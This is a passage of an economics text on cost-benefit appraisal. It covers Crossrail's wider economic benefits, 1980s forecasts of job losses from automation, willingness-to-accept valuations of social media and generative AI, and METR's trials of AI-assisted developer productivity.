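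The Department for Transport's 2005 discussion paper, *Transport, Wider Economic Benefits, and Impacts on GDP*, set out how to calculate them. The largest part comes from tax. Suppose a woman in east London earns £30,000 near home and could earn £36,000 in the City, but the journey is too long. After 30% tax, the better job would bring her an extra £4,200. If the new line persuades her to take it, her own gain cannot be more than the value of the time the line saves her, or she would have taken the job already. The time savings therefore cover her benefit in full but leave out the £1,800 of extra tax, which benefits other people.

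Another type of benefit comes from agglomeration. Firms tend to be more productive when they are close to many other firms and workers, because they can hire specialists and learn from each other. A company that moves to the City makes its neighbours slightly more productive, and they don't pay it for that. Dan Graham and colleagues estimated this effect from data on firms across the British economy. They designed the estimates to exclude gains that a conventional appraisal already measures, according to REF's *Economic impacts of transport investments for appraisal and decision making*, an account of the research written for a national assessment of universities.

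The last part comes from imperfect competition. Faster business travel lowers firms' costs, so they produce more. If they charge more than their goods cost to make, as the flour mill did, customers value the extra output above its cost. The Department for Transport allowed for this by adding 10% to business time savings.

| Crossrail, 2005 (£ million, present value) | Welfare | GDP |
|---|---|---|
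| Business time savings | 4,847 | 4,847 |
| Commuting time savings | 4,152 | – |
| Leisure time savings | 3,833 | – |
| More people in work | – | 872 |
| Moves to more productive jobs | – | 10,772 |
| Agglomeration | 3,094 | 3,094 |
| Imperfect competition | 485 | 485 |
| Tax on the extra output | 3,580 | – |
| Total | 19,991 | 20,070 |

The tax figure is 40% of the output of people entering work plus 30% of the extra output of people changing jobs. The wider benefits total £7,159 million, which raises the conventional £12,832 million by 56%.

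The two totals are almost equal by coincidence, and adding them would count about £8.4 billion twice. The GDP total excludes the hours that commuters and holidaymakers save, and the welfare total excludes most of the £10.8 billion from better jobs, because workers give up time, money and leisure to get it. Adding higher rents near stations to the time savings would also be double counting, because better transport raises those rents and so passes much of the passengers' gain to landlords.

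### How the estimates moved

Most of the £7 billion in wider benefits depended on a forecast that Crossrail would bring about 35,000 extra jobs to central London. The argument was that these jobs could not go there without the line because the existing trains were full. If they would have gone there anyway, perhaps with the help of longer Underground trains, most of those benefits cannot be credited to Crossrail.

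The company recalculated the benefits before construction began. Crossrail (2007) used newer estimates of agglomeration, removed a cap on the growth in output of relocated jobs, and assumed that migrants from abroad could fill some of the new posts. As with American railroads, the estimated benefits depended partly on whether the population could grow. By 2009 Crossrail put the wider benefits at around £15 billion, about twice the 2005 figure, though some of the rise may reflect a change in the price base.

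These figures influenced the decision to build the line, as did the settlement of its funding and the role of the Mayor, according to *The Evolution of London's Crossrail Scheme*, a working paper published by the OECD. In the early 2000s, appraisers had put the ratio of benefits to costs at about 1.8, counting only time savings and other transport benefits. By March 2020, with the line more than a year late and over budget, that ratio had fallen to 1.37, or 1.88 with wider benefits included, according to the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021).

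### British guidance today

The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A2.1 Wider Economic Impacts Appraisal* (2026) sorts benefits by how well analysts can measure them. Every appraisal starts with the benefits to travellers, calculated on the assumption that the scheme does not change land use. Analysts can then calculate an "adjusted" benefit-cost ratio, which adds the tax paid by people who enter work, the effect of imperfect competition, and the agglomeration that comes from faster travel between existing firms and homes. If a scheme meets further conditions, they can also report an "indicative" ratio, which includes gains that depend on firms, homes and jobs moving, such as those from a shift to more productive jobs.

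Under these rules, about £3.2 billion of Crossrail's 2005 wider benefits, the tax on moves to better jobs, would count only towards the indicative ratio, as would the share of agglomeration benefits from the 35,000 extra jobs. The methods also do not capture migration from abroad, which the 2007 estimates included.

The rule of a half breaks down when a scheme changes land use a lot. If a new station leads to thousands of new flats, their residents fill the trains and roads, and the journey times in the original forecast are no longer accurate. The Department for Transport says analysts cannot know in advance whether travellers' benefits will be larger or smaller than the standard calculation suggests. They can estimate the difference with a separate economic model or, where a housing development could not go ahead without the scheme, from the rise in the land's value.

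The department also tells analysts to assume that every job a scheme creates in one place comes from somewhere else, unless the promoter has credible evidence that the job adds to the national total. HM Treasury applies the same principle to all public spending, and an official who wants to claim a national increase in jobs needs approval from their organisation's chief economist.

In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (May 2026), a panel considered whether the guidance can handle projects that transform a place. The panel imagines a district with few jobs and low productivity, where a better train service lets more people commute in at any given wage. In most places, employment and productivity would both rise a little. But if the district is close to a tipping point, a small improvement could attract enough firms for others to follow, and employment would jump.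 Withdrawing the service later would reduce employment somewhat but would not return the district to its old state, so the baseline for withdrawing the service would be quite different from the baseline for introducing it.

By the same reasoning, a huge project in a district far from its tipping point might achieve very little. The panel therefore says that size alone does not make a project transformational, and that such change almost always needs other policies too, such as worker training and land for building. HM Treasury is trying this out in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth, where officials appraise local investments as a package, according to its one-year update on the Green Book review.

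Two changes that HM Treasury made in February 2026 may help long-lived projects like railways. It told officials not to reject a proposal only because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold. It also told them to run an extra test, at a lower discount rate, on projects that last more than 50 years. According to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026), the test rate starts at 3%, against a standard rate that then started at 3.5%, and both fall after 30 years. The department counts a new railway's benefits for 60 years after it opens, and a steady benefit over that period is worth about 11% more at the test rate than at the standard rate.

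### What the evaluations could attribute to the line

The Elizabeth line opened in May 2022. Passengers made 210 million journeys on it in the year to spring 2024, close to the pre-pandemic forecast and above the optimistic post-pandemic one. In its 2024 report TfL estimated that about 35% of the demand had moved from the Underground, the Docklands Light Railway and National Rail. Another 38% was either new or came from a source TfL could not identify. TfL did not have the data to separate new trips from trips that people used to make by car, bus, bicycle or on foot.

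Arup, the consultancy that TfL hired to evaluate the line, later produced a narrower figure of 71,000 additional public transport trips on an average weekday, according to Huseyin (2025), in *Transport use in capital driven up by Elizabeth line's popularity*. That is roughly a tenth of the line's daily journeys. The Department for Transport's review panel rejects the common criticism that extra traffic cancels out a transport scheme's benefit by filling the new space. It reasons that people who choose to make a new trip must value it, and gives the Elizabeth line as an example.

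The figures on jobs and homes are much weaker. TfL reports that 60% of London's employment growth between 2015 and 2022 happened within a kilometre of an Elizabeth line station, but nearly all of that growth came before the line opened. Some firms may have moved in anticipation, but the planners also put stations where many people already worked, and we can't separate these explanations using this figure alone.

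TfL also found that the number of homes within a kilometre of a station grew 14% more in east London, and 8% more in west London, than in the area within three kilometres. A developer who builds beside a station instead of two kilometres away widens this gap without adding any homes to London. Donaldson and Hornbeck found the same problem when they compared counties with and without railroads, so they used each county's market access instead.

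Newspapers were less careful. City AM's *Elizabeth Line has helped create 400k jobs in and around London* gives a figure more than ten times the number the appraisers forecast for central London. Under the official assumption of full displacement, most or all of those jobs would count as moved from elsewhere.

Even the benefit-cost ratio is unclear. TfL's report gives it as 1.9, based on 2021 estimates, and says this excludes wider benefits such as new homes and jobs. That is much higher than the previous year's estimate of 1.37 for transport benefits, reported by the National Audit Office, and almost identical to the 1.88 that included wider benefits. TfL does not explain the difference.

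### Do added benefits invite optimism?

Critics worry that counting wider benefits gives promoters one more number to inflate. An organisation that wants to build a railway pays the consultants who forecast how many firms will move. The Department for Transport's panel admits that such forecasts can be highly speculative and that officials may lack the expertise to check them. TfL also has a reason to want good results. The BBC's *Rise in jobs and homes near Elizabeth line* notes that TfL's studies will help it ask the government for money for Crossrail 2 and an extension of the Bakerloo line.

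Defenders reply that leaving out wider benefits amounts to estimating them at zero, which the evidence on agglomeration and tax contradicts. They also point out that analysts can count only benefits that arise from specific market failures, must assume displacement, and must report the least certain gains separately. HM Treasury also requires analysts to cut estimated benefits and raise estimated costs by the average error of similar past projects. The panel found these methods sound and recommended against making them more elaborate.

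Crossrail's record suggests the critics' suspicion is reasonable but partly misdirected. The line's benefit-cost ratio, counting only transport benefits, fell from about 1.8 to 1.37 before it opened, largely because of construction costs and delays. The panel thinks costs get too little scrutiny. The safeguards on wider benefits limit how much each relocated job can be worth, but the number of relocated jobs still depends on what would have happened without the line.

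In 2022 TfL planned to publish a second study of the line's effects on jobs, homes and communities about five years after opening, along with a review of the line's value for money. By October 2023 the line carried one in eight TfL journeys, excluding buses, so the evaluators will struggle to find a part of London that the line has not affected.

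## Forecasts of job losses from automation in the 1980s

Some of the best-known American forecasts of how computers would affect jobs ended in 2000, so they can be checked against the official employment figures. In the early 1980s the United States was coming out of its worst recession since the 1930s, and factories were buying their first robots. Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel Prize for inventing input-output analysis, and his New York University colleague Faye Duchin estimated how many workers an automated economy would need. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, studied the same question for manufacturing.

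### Counting welders

The simplest forecasts compared machines with people task by task. OTA's *Automation and the Workplace* (1983) describes this method, which it calls an engineering estimate. The analyst works out how many robots could make a given volume of welds and compares that with the number of welders who would otherwise make them.

This calculation treats the number of welds, the design of the product and the kinds of job people do as fixed. OTA collected several forecasts from the press that seemed to rest on such calculations. In one, a director of the consultancy Arthur D. Little predicted that automation would shrink the factory workforce by 20% to 25% within a decade. According to official payroll figures, manufacturing employment fell 3%, from about 17.4 million jobs in 1982 to 16.8 million in 1992. Measured from 1981, before the worst of the recession, the fall was about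 10%.

### A two-industry economy

Input-output analysis improves on this by tracing what industries buy from each other. Suppose an economy has only two industries, with sales in millions of dollars:

| | Bought by goods makers | Bought by service firms | Bought by final users | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Services | 200 | 400 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Workers | 10,000 | 30,000 | – | – |

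Final users are households, governments, investors and foreign customers, and their purchases are called final demand. Dividing each column by that industry's output gives its recipe. A million dollars of services takes $100,000 of goods, $200,000 of other services and 15 workers. A million dollars of goods takes $300,000 of goods, $200,000 of services and 10 workers. If G and S are the two outputs, then

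G = 0.3G + 0.1S + 500

S = 0.2G + 0.2S + 1,400

The numbers 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 are the input-output coefficients. They stay fixed unless the analyst changes them, so firms use inputs in the same proportions however much they produce and whatever the inputs cost. If typists become more expensive, offices hire just as many. The elasticity of substitution between inputs is therefore zero, whereas Hornbeck and Rotemberg assumed it was one.

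Now suppose that, for each million dollars of services, office computers cut the workers needed from 15 to 12 but raise the goods that service firms have to buy from $100,000 to $120,000. An engineering estimate would put the loss at 3 × 2,000, or 6,000 jobs. Solving the equations with the new input requirements and the same final demand gives outputs of about $1,060 million of goods and $2,015 million of services, which take 34,800 workers instead of 40,000. The loss is 5,200 jobs rather than 6,000 because about 800 people now make the extra goods and what goes into them.

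But if services get cheaper, people may buy more of them. Final users would have to buy about 21% more to bring the total back to 40,000. The table doesn't show whether they would, so the analyst needs a separate estimate of final demand.

### What Leontief and Duchin compared

Leontief and Duchin's model covered 85 industries and more than 50 occupations. In a paper printed in the OTA memorandum, Duchin explains that it also included the stock of equipment each industry needs. If offices were going to use more computers in 1990, the model calculated how many people would have to build them in the years before.

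The researchers changed the recipes by hand, using case studies. For robots, they identified 45 industries likely to buy them, seven occupations that would lose work and two that would gain it. They then varied the assumptions, such as whether an extra mechanic was needed for every three robots or every six, and whether each industry bought twice as many robots.

Leontief and Duchin compared each scenario with a baseline in which production recipes stayed as they were in the latest official tables. This differs from HM Treasury's "business as usual" because offices without computers would still have bought better copiers and telephones. Leontief and Duchin let household and government purchases grow over time, but when comparing technologies they used the same growth in every scenario, so only investment responded to automation.

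Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin's final report, *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000*, appeared in April 1984. It projected that with rapid automation, the economy would need over 20 million fewer workers in 2000 than in the baseline, a reduction of a little more than a tenth. Clerical workers would fall from 17.8% of all workers in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000.

### What happened by 2000

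| | Forecast | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | Over 20 million fewer needed in 2000 than with unchanged technology | 105 million employed in 1984, 137 million in 2000 |
| Clerical share of employment | Down 6.4 percentage points, 1978–2000 (Leontief and Duchin, rapid automation) | Down about 2.5 points, 1983–2000 |
| Manufacturing jobs | Fewer than otherwise, but no sudden fall (OTA) | 17.9 million in 1984, 17.3 million in 2000 |

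The fall in unemployment from 7.5% to 4% between 1984 and 2000 does not refute the figure of 20 million, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the economy had kept its 1970s technology.

The clerical forecast correctly predicted that clerical workers' share of employment would fall, but the share fell about half as fast as predicted, and the number of clerical workers rose from about 16.4 million to 18.7 million. The comparison is rough because the occupational categories changed in 1983. Hunt and Hunt (1986) point out in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* that the clerical job losses some people had predicted in the 1960s never came. Clerical workers grew from under a tenth of American employees in 1940 to a fifth in 1980.

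### Slow adoption or growing demand?

A forecast can overstate job losses because firms adopt the machines slowly, or because they sell more once they have them. Total employment alone is not enough to tell which happened. In the two-industry economy, 40,000 workers would be needed if every office bought computers and final users bought 21% more services, and about 40,000 if half the offices bought computers and final users bought 10% more. The two cases differ in output and in workers per unit of output, which shows how much labour firms saved.

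Factories adopted the new machines slowly. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a program instead of an operator's hands, made up 0.5% of metalworking machine tools in 1968 and only 4.7% in 1983, according to *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). Yet Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori estimated in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (1987) that numerical control was technically possible for nearly half of metalworking machine tools. Hunt and Hunt forecast in 1983 that the United States would have 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, but it had roughly 40,000.

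Hunt and Hunt expected robots to replace 100,000 to 200,000 workers, around 1% of manufacturing jobs, so even a large error about robots would barely change a forecast of total manufacturing employment. Errors about demand matter far more. Factory output grew by more than half between 1984 and 2000 while employment hardly changed, so the workers needed per unit of output fell by more than a third. A forecaster who predicted that fall exactly but assumed output would stay at its 1984 level would have forecast about 11.5 million manufacturing jobs in 2000, nearly 6 million too few. Some of the measured output growth comes from statisticians counting a faster computer as more output, which makes the fall in workers needed in ordinary factories look larger than it was.

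Much of that growth would have happened without automation, and Leontief and Duchin's projections allowed for growth. But they left out the extra demand that automation itself creates. Ayres and colleagues call this omission a drawback of the model, since cheaper production can lower prices and so raise sales.

Bank tellers, who are clerical workers in American statistics, show how automation can reduce staffing per workplace without reducing total employment much. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, an article by the economist David Autor, describes how cash machines cut the number of tellers per urban branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. The machines also made branches cheaper to run, and banks, helped by looser regulation, opened over 40% more of them, so the total number of tellers stayed roughly the same. An analyst who predicted the fall in staffing per branch perfectly,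 but assumed a fixed number of branches, would have forecast the loss of more than a third of the jobs.

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, list four ways an economy can replace the work that automation removes. The automating industry may sell more, its suppliers and customers may expand, spending may shift towards other industries, and total demand may rise. Leontief and Duchin's model included the links between industries and the extra investment, but not the responses to lower prices and higher incomes. In four decades of data from many countries, Autor and Salomons found that automating industries lost jobs but that gains elsewhere more than made up for them. Labour's share of income did not recover in the same way.

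### Jobs without a name

Both kinds of forecast also needed a list of occupations. The US government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* had no entry for a robot technician. OTA found that the closest entry was for someone who tended machines that made things out of paper and cardboard. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had traced many of the largest errors in its past forecasts to wrong guesses about the mix of occupations in each industry.

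Even in familiar occupations, employment did not change as a task count would suggest. OTA reported in 1984 that computer-aided design had made engineering work easier and cheaper, and that employers had responded by hiring more engineers. It is hard to say how much of the error in the clerical forecast came from new kinds of work, because a secretary in 2000 often did tasks that nobody did in 1978 and still counted as a secretary.

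### What the missing 20 million workers meant

Leontief and Duchin can fairly say that they never predicted mass unemployment. They calculated labour requirements, the number of workers needed to produce a given list of goods and services. If automation lets a country produce the same list with 20 million fewer people, those people can make something else. *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), the published version of their study, concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed a smooth transition.

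If the 20 million jobs forecast to be lost were a little over a tenth of the baseline total, the baseline economy needed well over 150 million workers. The whole American labour force in 2000, including the unemployed, was about 143 million. Nobody would therefore have been available to fill most of the "lost" jobs, and without automation or some other improvement the country could not have produced the projected goods.

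Like Fogel's social saving, the 20 million figure measures the resources saved on a fixed quantity. Neither is a prediction of what people would actually have done, so it is a mistake to read the 20 million as a count of people put out of work.

The defence is weaker for the clerical forecast, which was stated as a share of employment. Such a figure looks like a prediction about the labour market, and people choosing a career could reasonably have used it as one.

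### How OTA dealt with indirect effects

OTA's staff relied on case studies, site visits and interviews rather than a national model, and mostly studied the firms and industries that would use the machines. They wrote that measuring indirect effects required a model of how industries are linked and how those links respond to prices and technology, and that the data were not good enough to do this fully. They called Leontief and Duchin's study a major advance, and agreed that automation could spread without large increases in national unemployment before 2000.

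The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was sceptical of economic models. Its 1983 memorandum warned that a big model can look more thorough than it is, and that its results are best read as the demand for workers rather than as employment. Leontief and Duchin needed the same distinction to defend their results a year later. OTA did think models were useful for showing whether displaced workers could find similar work in other industries, which engineering estimates can't do.

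OTA came closest to addressing the problem of a moving baseline in a footnote about West Germany. Researchers there found that the job reductions associated with numerically controlled tools shrank between 1973 and 1979. Later buyers were more often small firms with less to gain, and more often replaced old equipment instead of expanding. A displacement rate measured on early buyers would therefore have been too high for later ones, so OTA advised that such estimates allow for changes in baseline conditions.

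Other studies tried to include demand in their models. In 1981, an Austrian team led by Peter Fleissner estimated final demand with a separate statistical model, though Ayres and colleagues say this work also left out the effect of lower prices. McCurdy's *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change* separated the occupational shifts in Canada caused by productivity from those caused by changes in final demand.

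OTA's manufacturing forecast held up well until 2000 but poorly after that. The United States lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs over the following decade, and import competition was a major cause. OTA had said in 1984 that demand and trade would affect employment much more than production technology would. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections*, reports that production workers fell from 8.2% of the workforce in 2000 to 6.1% in 2019.

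The number of jobs is the wrong total for a cost-benefit analysis because it can rise even as displaced workers lose earnings. Economists Louis Jacobson and Robert Levy told OTA in 1982 that workers displaced from industries such as steel and cars typically lost about two years' earnings, half of it because they never caught up with what they would have earned. They estimated that natural turnover could absorb about two-thirds of a 5% job cut in such an industry in a normal year, and the remaining workers would be displaced.

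## Social media and chatbots: what users would accept to give them up

A cost-benefit analysis measures benefits in money, but most people pay nothing for Instagram or ChatGPT. So economists ask people how much money they would take to go without the product for a while. The smallest sum a person would take is called their willingness to accept.

### Paying people to log off

People can say anything when their answers have no consequences, so careful researchers use real payments. Each participant names the smallest sum they would accept to quit, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as that sum, they receive the offer and must quit. Otherwise nothing changes. Participants can't gain by misstating their figure, and they may lose. For example, a woman who would give up Facebook for a month for $60 but says $100 would miss an $80 offer that would have left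 her $20 better off.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, ran experiments of this kind with 19,923 American users of four platforms. The average user valued Facebook at $101 a month, Instagram at $91, LinkedIn at $87 and X at $78. Multiplying these values by each platform's number of users gives a consumer surplus of $215 billion a year for Facebook and $53 billion for X.

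Each of these people put a price on leaving for a month while everyone else stayed. The Facebook total adds up about 177 million such answers, as though each user were the only one leaving. A student whose friends plan their weekends on Instagram would want to be paid for the weekends she would miss by quitting alone. She would not miss them if Instagram did not exist, because her friends would plan them some other way.

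### Two kinds of surplus

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate the two situations with a little algebra. Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what they get from not using it. If the price is p, then for a user

individual surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0)

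The individual surplus compares using a product with being the only person who quits. The product market surplus compares using it with a world where nobody does. Most earlier studies assumed that people who don't use a product are unaffected by those who do, which makes the two measures identical. If other people's use makes abstaining worse, the individual surplus overstates the product's benefit. In a product market trap, the individual surplus is positive but the product market surplus is negative, so people keep using a product they wish did not exist.

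### What students would pay to quit together

The researchers tested this in 2023 on American undergraduates recruited through a company called College Pulse. The main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 336 students who did not use TikTok and 25 who did not use Instagram. Users first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The researchers then described a possible campus-wide study and asked how much users would need if all other participants had also been asked to deactivate their accounts for money.

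Finally, students chose between having all participants quit, including themselves, and having everyone stay. One randomly chosen student would decide for the whole group. The researchers promised to pay each of the others exactly the amount that person required, so that students wouldn't worry about harming the rest of the group. If a student preferred a joint shutdown without payment, the researchers offered a random sum of up to $200 to keep the platform running, then raised or lowered the offer after each answer to find out how much the student would give up for the shutdown.

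| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| User quits after other participants have been asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone quits, average user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone quits, average non-user | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

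By these averages, a surplus can be positive for each user and negative for the group. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 when everybody is on TikTok. Quitting alone would cost them another $55 and take them to −$79, so they stay. For 1,000 such users, the standard method gives a gain of $55,000, while a comparison with a campus that had no TikTok gives a loss of $24,000. Consistent with this, non-users put the harm of being off TikTok while others are on it at $65. That is somewhat less than $79, which makes sense if the people who mind least are the ones who stay off.

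An agreement to quit would be hard to keep. Even after the other participants had been asked to leave, about 70% of users would still want money to do so. The students seem to like being among the few on their campus who still have the app, which gives each of them a reason to break the agreement.

The standard measure also credits companies for making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. If that raises the amount a reluctant user would accept to quit from $40 to $50, an analyst using the standard method will record $10 of extra benefit.

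### How far to believe it

No campus shut down its TikTok accounts. The researchers had said they would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, but College Pulse had signed up only about 7% of undergraduates at the average university in the sample. The researchers admit that their wording "may come close to the boundary of deception", but say that students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average, and that those who thought it likelier did not value the platform more highly. Aral and colleagues also say that people answer truthfully when promised payment, even if researchers know they cannot carry out the offer. Still, a student who doubted the shutdown would happen had little reason to think hard about the answer, so the −$24 is closer to an ordinary survey response than the $55 is.

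The scales also differed, in that students could state a negative value for a joint shutdown but not for quitting alone, since anyone can leave TikTok for free. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recalculated the quit-alone averages as if everyone who asked for no money had valued the platform at −$210. The averages fell to $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, still well above the joint-shutdown figures.

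The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps such as Google Maps to check whether students simply dislike technology companies or other people's phones. Users valued these apps positively even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them. Asked why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned the fear of missing out.

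The sample is the bigger weakness. About seven in ten of the users were women, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% would prefer a world without Instagram, against 57% of those who joined, so a fair guess for all the Instagram users approached is about 47%. The researchers defend studying students because they are heavy users who matter for policy, but accept that older adults may feel less pressure and use the platforms more for information. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, which organises group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

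Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for a shared four-week break from it, but only a third want a world without it. Many of them seem to want a temporary break rather than its abolition. The evidence that an average student would be better off without Instagram is even weaker, because the joint value is only −$6 and the median user's is +$10.

### The surplus from generative AI

In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. AI companies' American revenue from it was about $7 billion, according to the economists' *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In his slides, Collis calculates the surplus as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12.

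The $98 is an average of widely varying answers. In the slides, 44% of users would give up AI tools for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse $400. The average is the area under a plot of the share of users who refuse at each price. About half of that area lies between $150 and $400, where at most 28% of users still refuse, so the average depends heavily on how seriously a minority answered.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person one yes-or-no question, whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT and Claude for a month for a hypothetical payment, drawn at random between $1 and $500. Between the two surveys, the average valuation rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from about $3 to about $11. With 115 million users, the yearly total reached $172 billion.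 The latest update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. All of that growth came from new users, since the average valuation fell slightly between March and July.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list reasons the figure may be too low. They cap valuations at $500, an amount 12% of respondents refused, and losing AI for a year might hurt people more than losing it for twelve separate months. The figure may also be too high, because people often overstate their valuations when no money changes hands.

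The researchers' survey uses the same baseline that failed for TikTok, in which each respondent imagines losing AI while colleagues, classmates and rivals keep it. The researchers say they did not do a full welfare analysis and left out effects on others. They did not ask users what they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to stop using AI.

### Private and competitive uses

Much of what people do with chatbots is private. If a man asks ChatGPT how to unblock a sink, his neighbours' use of it does not leave him worse off. For such uses, being the only person to give up AI is much the same as living in a world without it, so the standard measure works. Chatbots also lack most of what makes TikTok social, since conversations with them usually have no audience and non-users miss little social activity.

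Other uses help one person at another's expense. A student who improves an essay with AI moves up the class ranking and moves someone else down, and a job applicant's AI-written letter can do the same. Work includes both kinds of use. An accountant who uses AI to finish a client's return sooner creates value, but one who uses it only to look better than a colleague at promotion time gains mostly at the colleague's expense.

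In the March 2026 survey, 83% of users used the tools to find information, 55% for practical guidance, 54% for writing and 49% for work. Frequent users had a median valuation about $37 a month higher than infrequent ones, and using AI for work was associated with about $9 more. Seeking information and practical guidance were also associated with higher valuations, while writing made no significant difference. This suggests that much of the surplus is private, though the categories are too broad to be sure. The trend over time is also hard to interpret, because competitive pressure should raise valuations as more people use AI, but better models should raise them too, and new users who care less about the tools lower the average.

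Researchers have measured the pressure directly only for schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child. One in every hundred parents could actually receive the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on their answer. Each parent gave a separate figure for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

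Parents offered $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of extra use by other teenagers. An increase in that use from 20% to 80% therefore raised their offers by about $11, or more than 60%, which implies a rise from roughly $18 to $29. If the same linear relationship held below 20%, parents would still pay around $14 when no other teenager used AI. By this rough estimate, other teenagers' use accounts for about half of what parents would pay at 80%.

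Rising demand alone does not prove that non-users are worse off. People also wanted telephones more as their friends got them, because the telephones became more useful. Parents might also have taken wide use as a sign of quality, but in follow-up experiments, telling them that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change how good they thought it was or whether they wanted schools to ban it. When parents were asked why they let their child use AI despite favouring a ban, about a fifth mentioned falling behind or similar pressures, which was the most common kind of answer.

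The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had used a chatbot without restrictions later scored nearly 20% worse on a maths test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but offered about as much for the subscription as other parents did. They were, however, more likely to prefer that no student used AI, at 57% against 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits.

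The researchers excluded about half of the people who started the two main experiments because they failed a question about how the payments worked. The question about banning AI involved no money, so it measured how many parents would prefer a ban but not how strongly. That share alone is not enough to determine whether AI in schoolwork leaves families better or worse off. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay for a joint shutdown, yet the average valuation among users was negative, because those who wanted Instagram gone felt more strongly than those who wanted to keep it.

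## Trials that lost their comparison: software developers and endoscopists

To find out how much AI speeds up work, researchers need some people to do the same work without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran such comparisons with software developers in 2025 and found that a growing share of them refused to work without AI, even for pay. Doctors in four Polish clinics still worked without AI on some days, but they may have become worse at doing so.

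### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Because the developers defined the jobs before the flip, splitting one job into several could not make AI look more productive.

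On the 136 tasks with AI allowed, the developers took 19% longer than on the 110 without it, after adjusting for difficulty (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which far stronger models have since replaced. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped less because the developers knew their code well and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines. The researchers cautioned against expecting the same result elsewhere.

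Randomly assigning tasks instead of people lets each developer serve as their own comparison, so one very fast developer can't skew the result by landing in the AI group. But the developers have to be willing to accept the random assignments. Becker and colleagues listed 21 factors that might have affected their result. One was that heavy AI users might have refused to take part, but the researchers had no clear evidence either way.

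### Tasks the developers kept back

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they entered over 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
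| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the later figures an unreliable signal, although they look like an improvement. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those surveyed had also held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

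Random assignment doesn't correct for developers' choice of which jobs to enter in a trial. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take two hours each unaided and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each unaided and two with AI. If she enters only the eight, the trial will show a 5% saving, which is correct for those eight. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts her work from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. This may overstate the saving, since without AI she might not have done the two long jobs.

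METR paid $50 an hour in the second trial instead of $150, which probably kept away more of the developers who value AI most. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut. But pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

Developers also dropped some tasks after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they dropped the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is.

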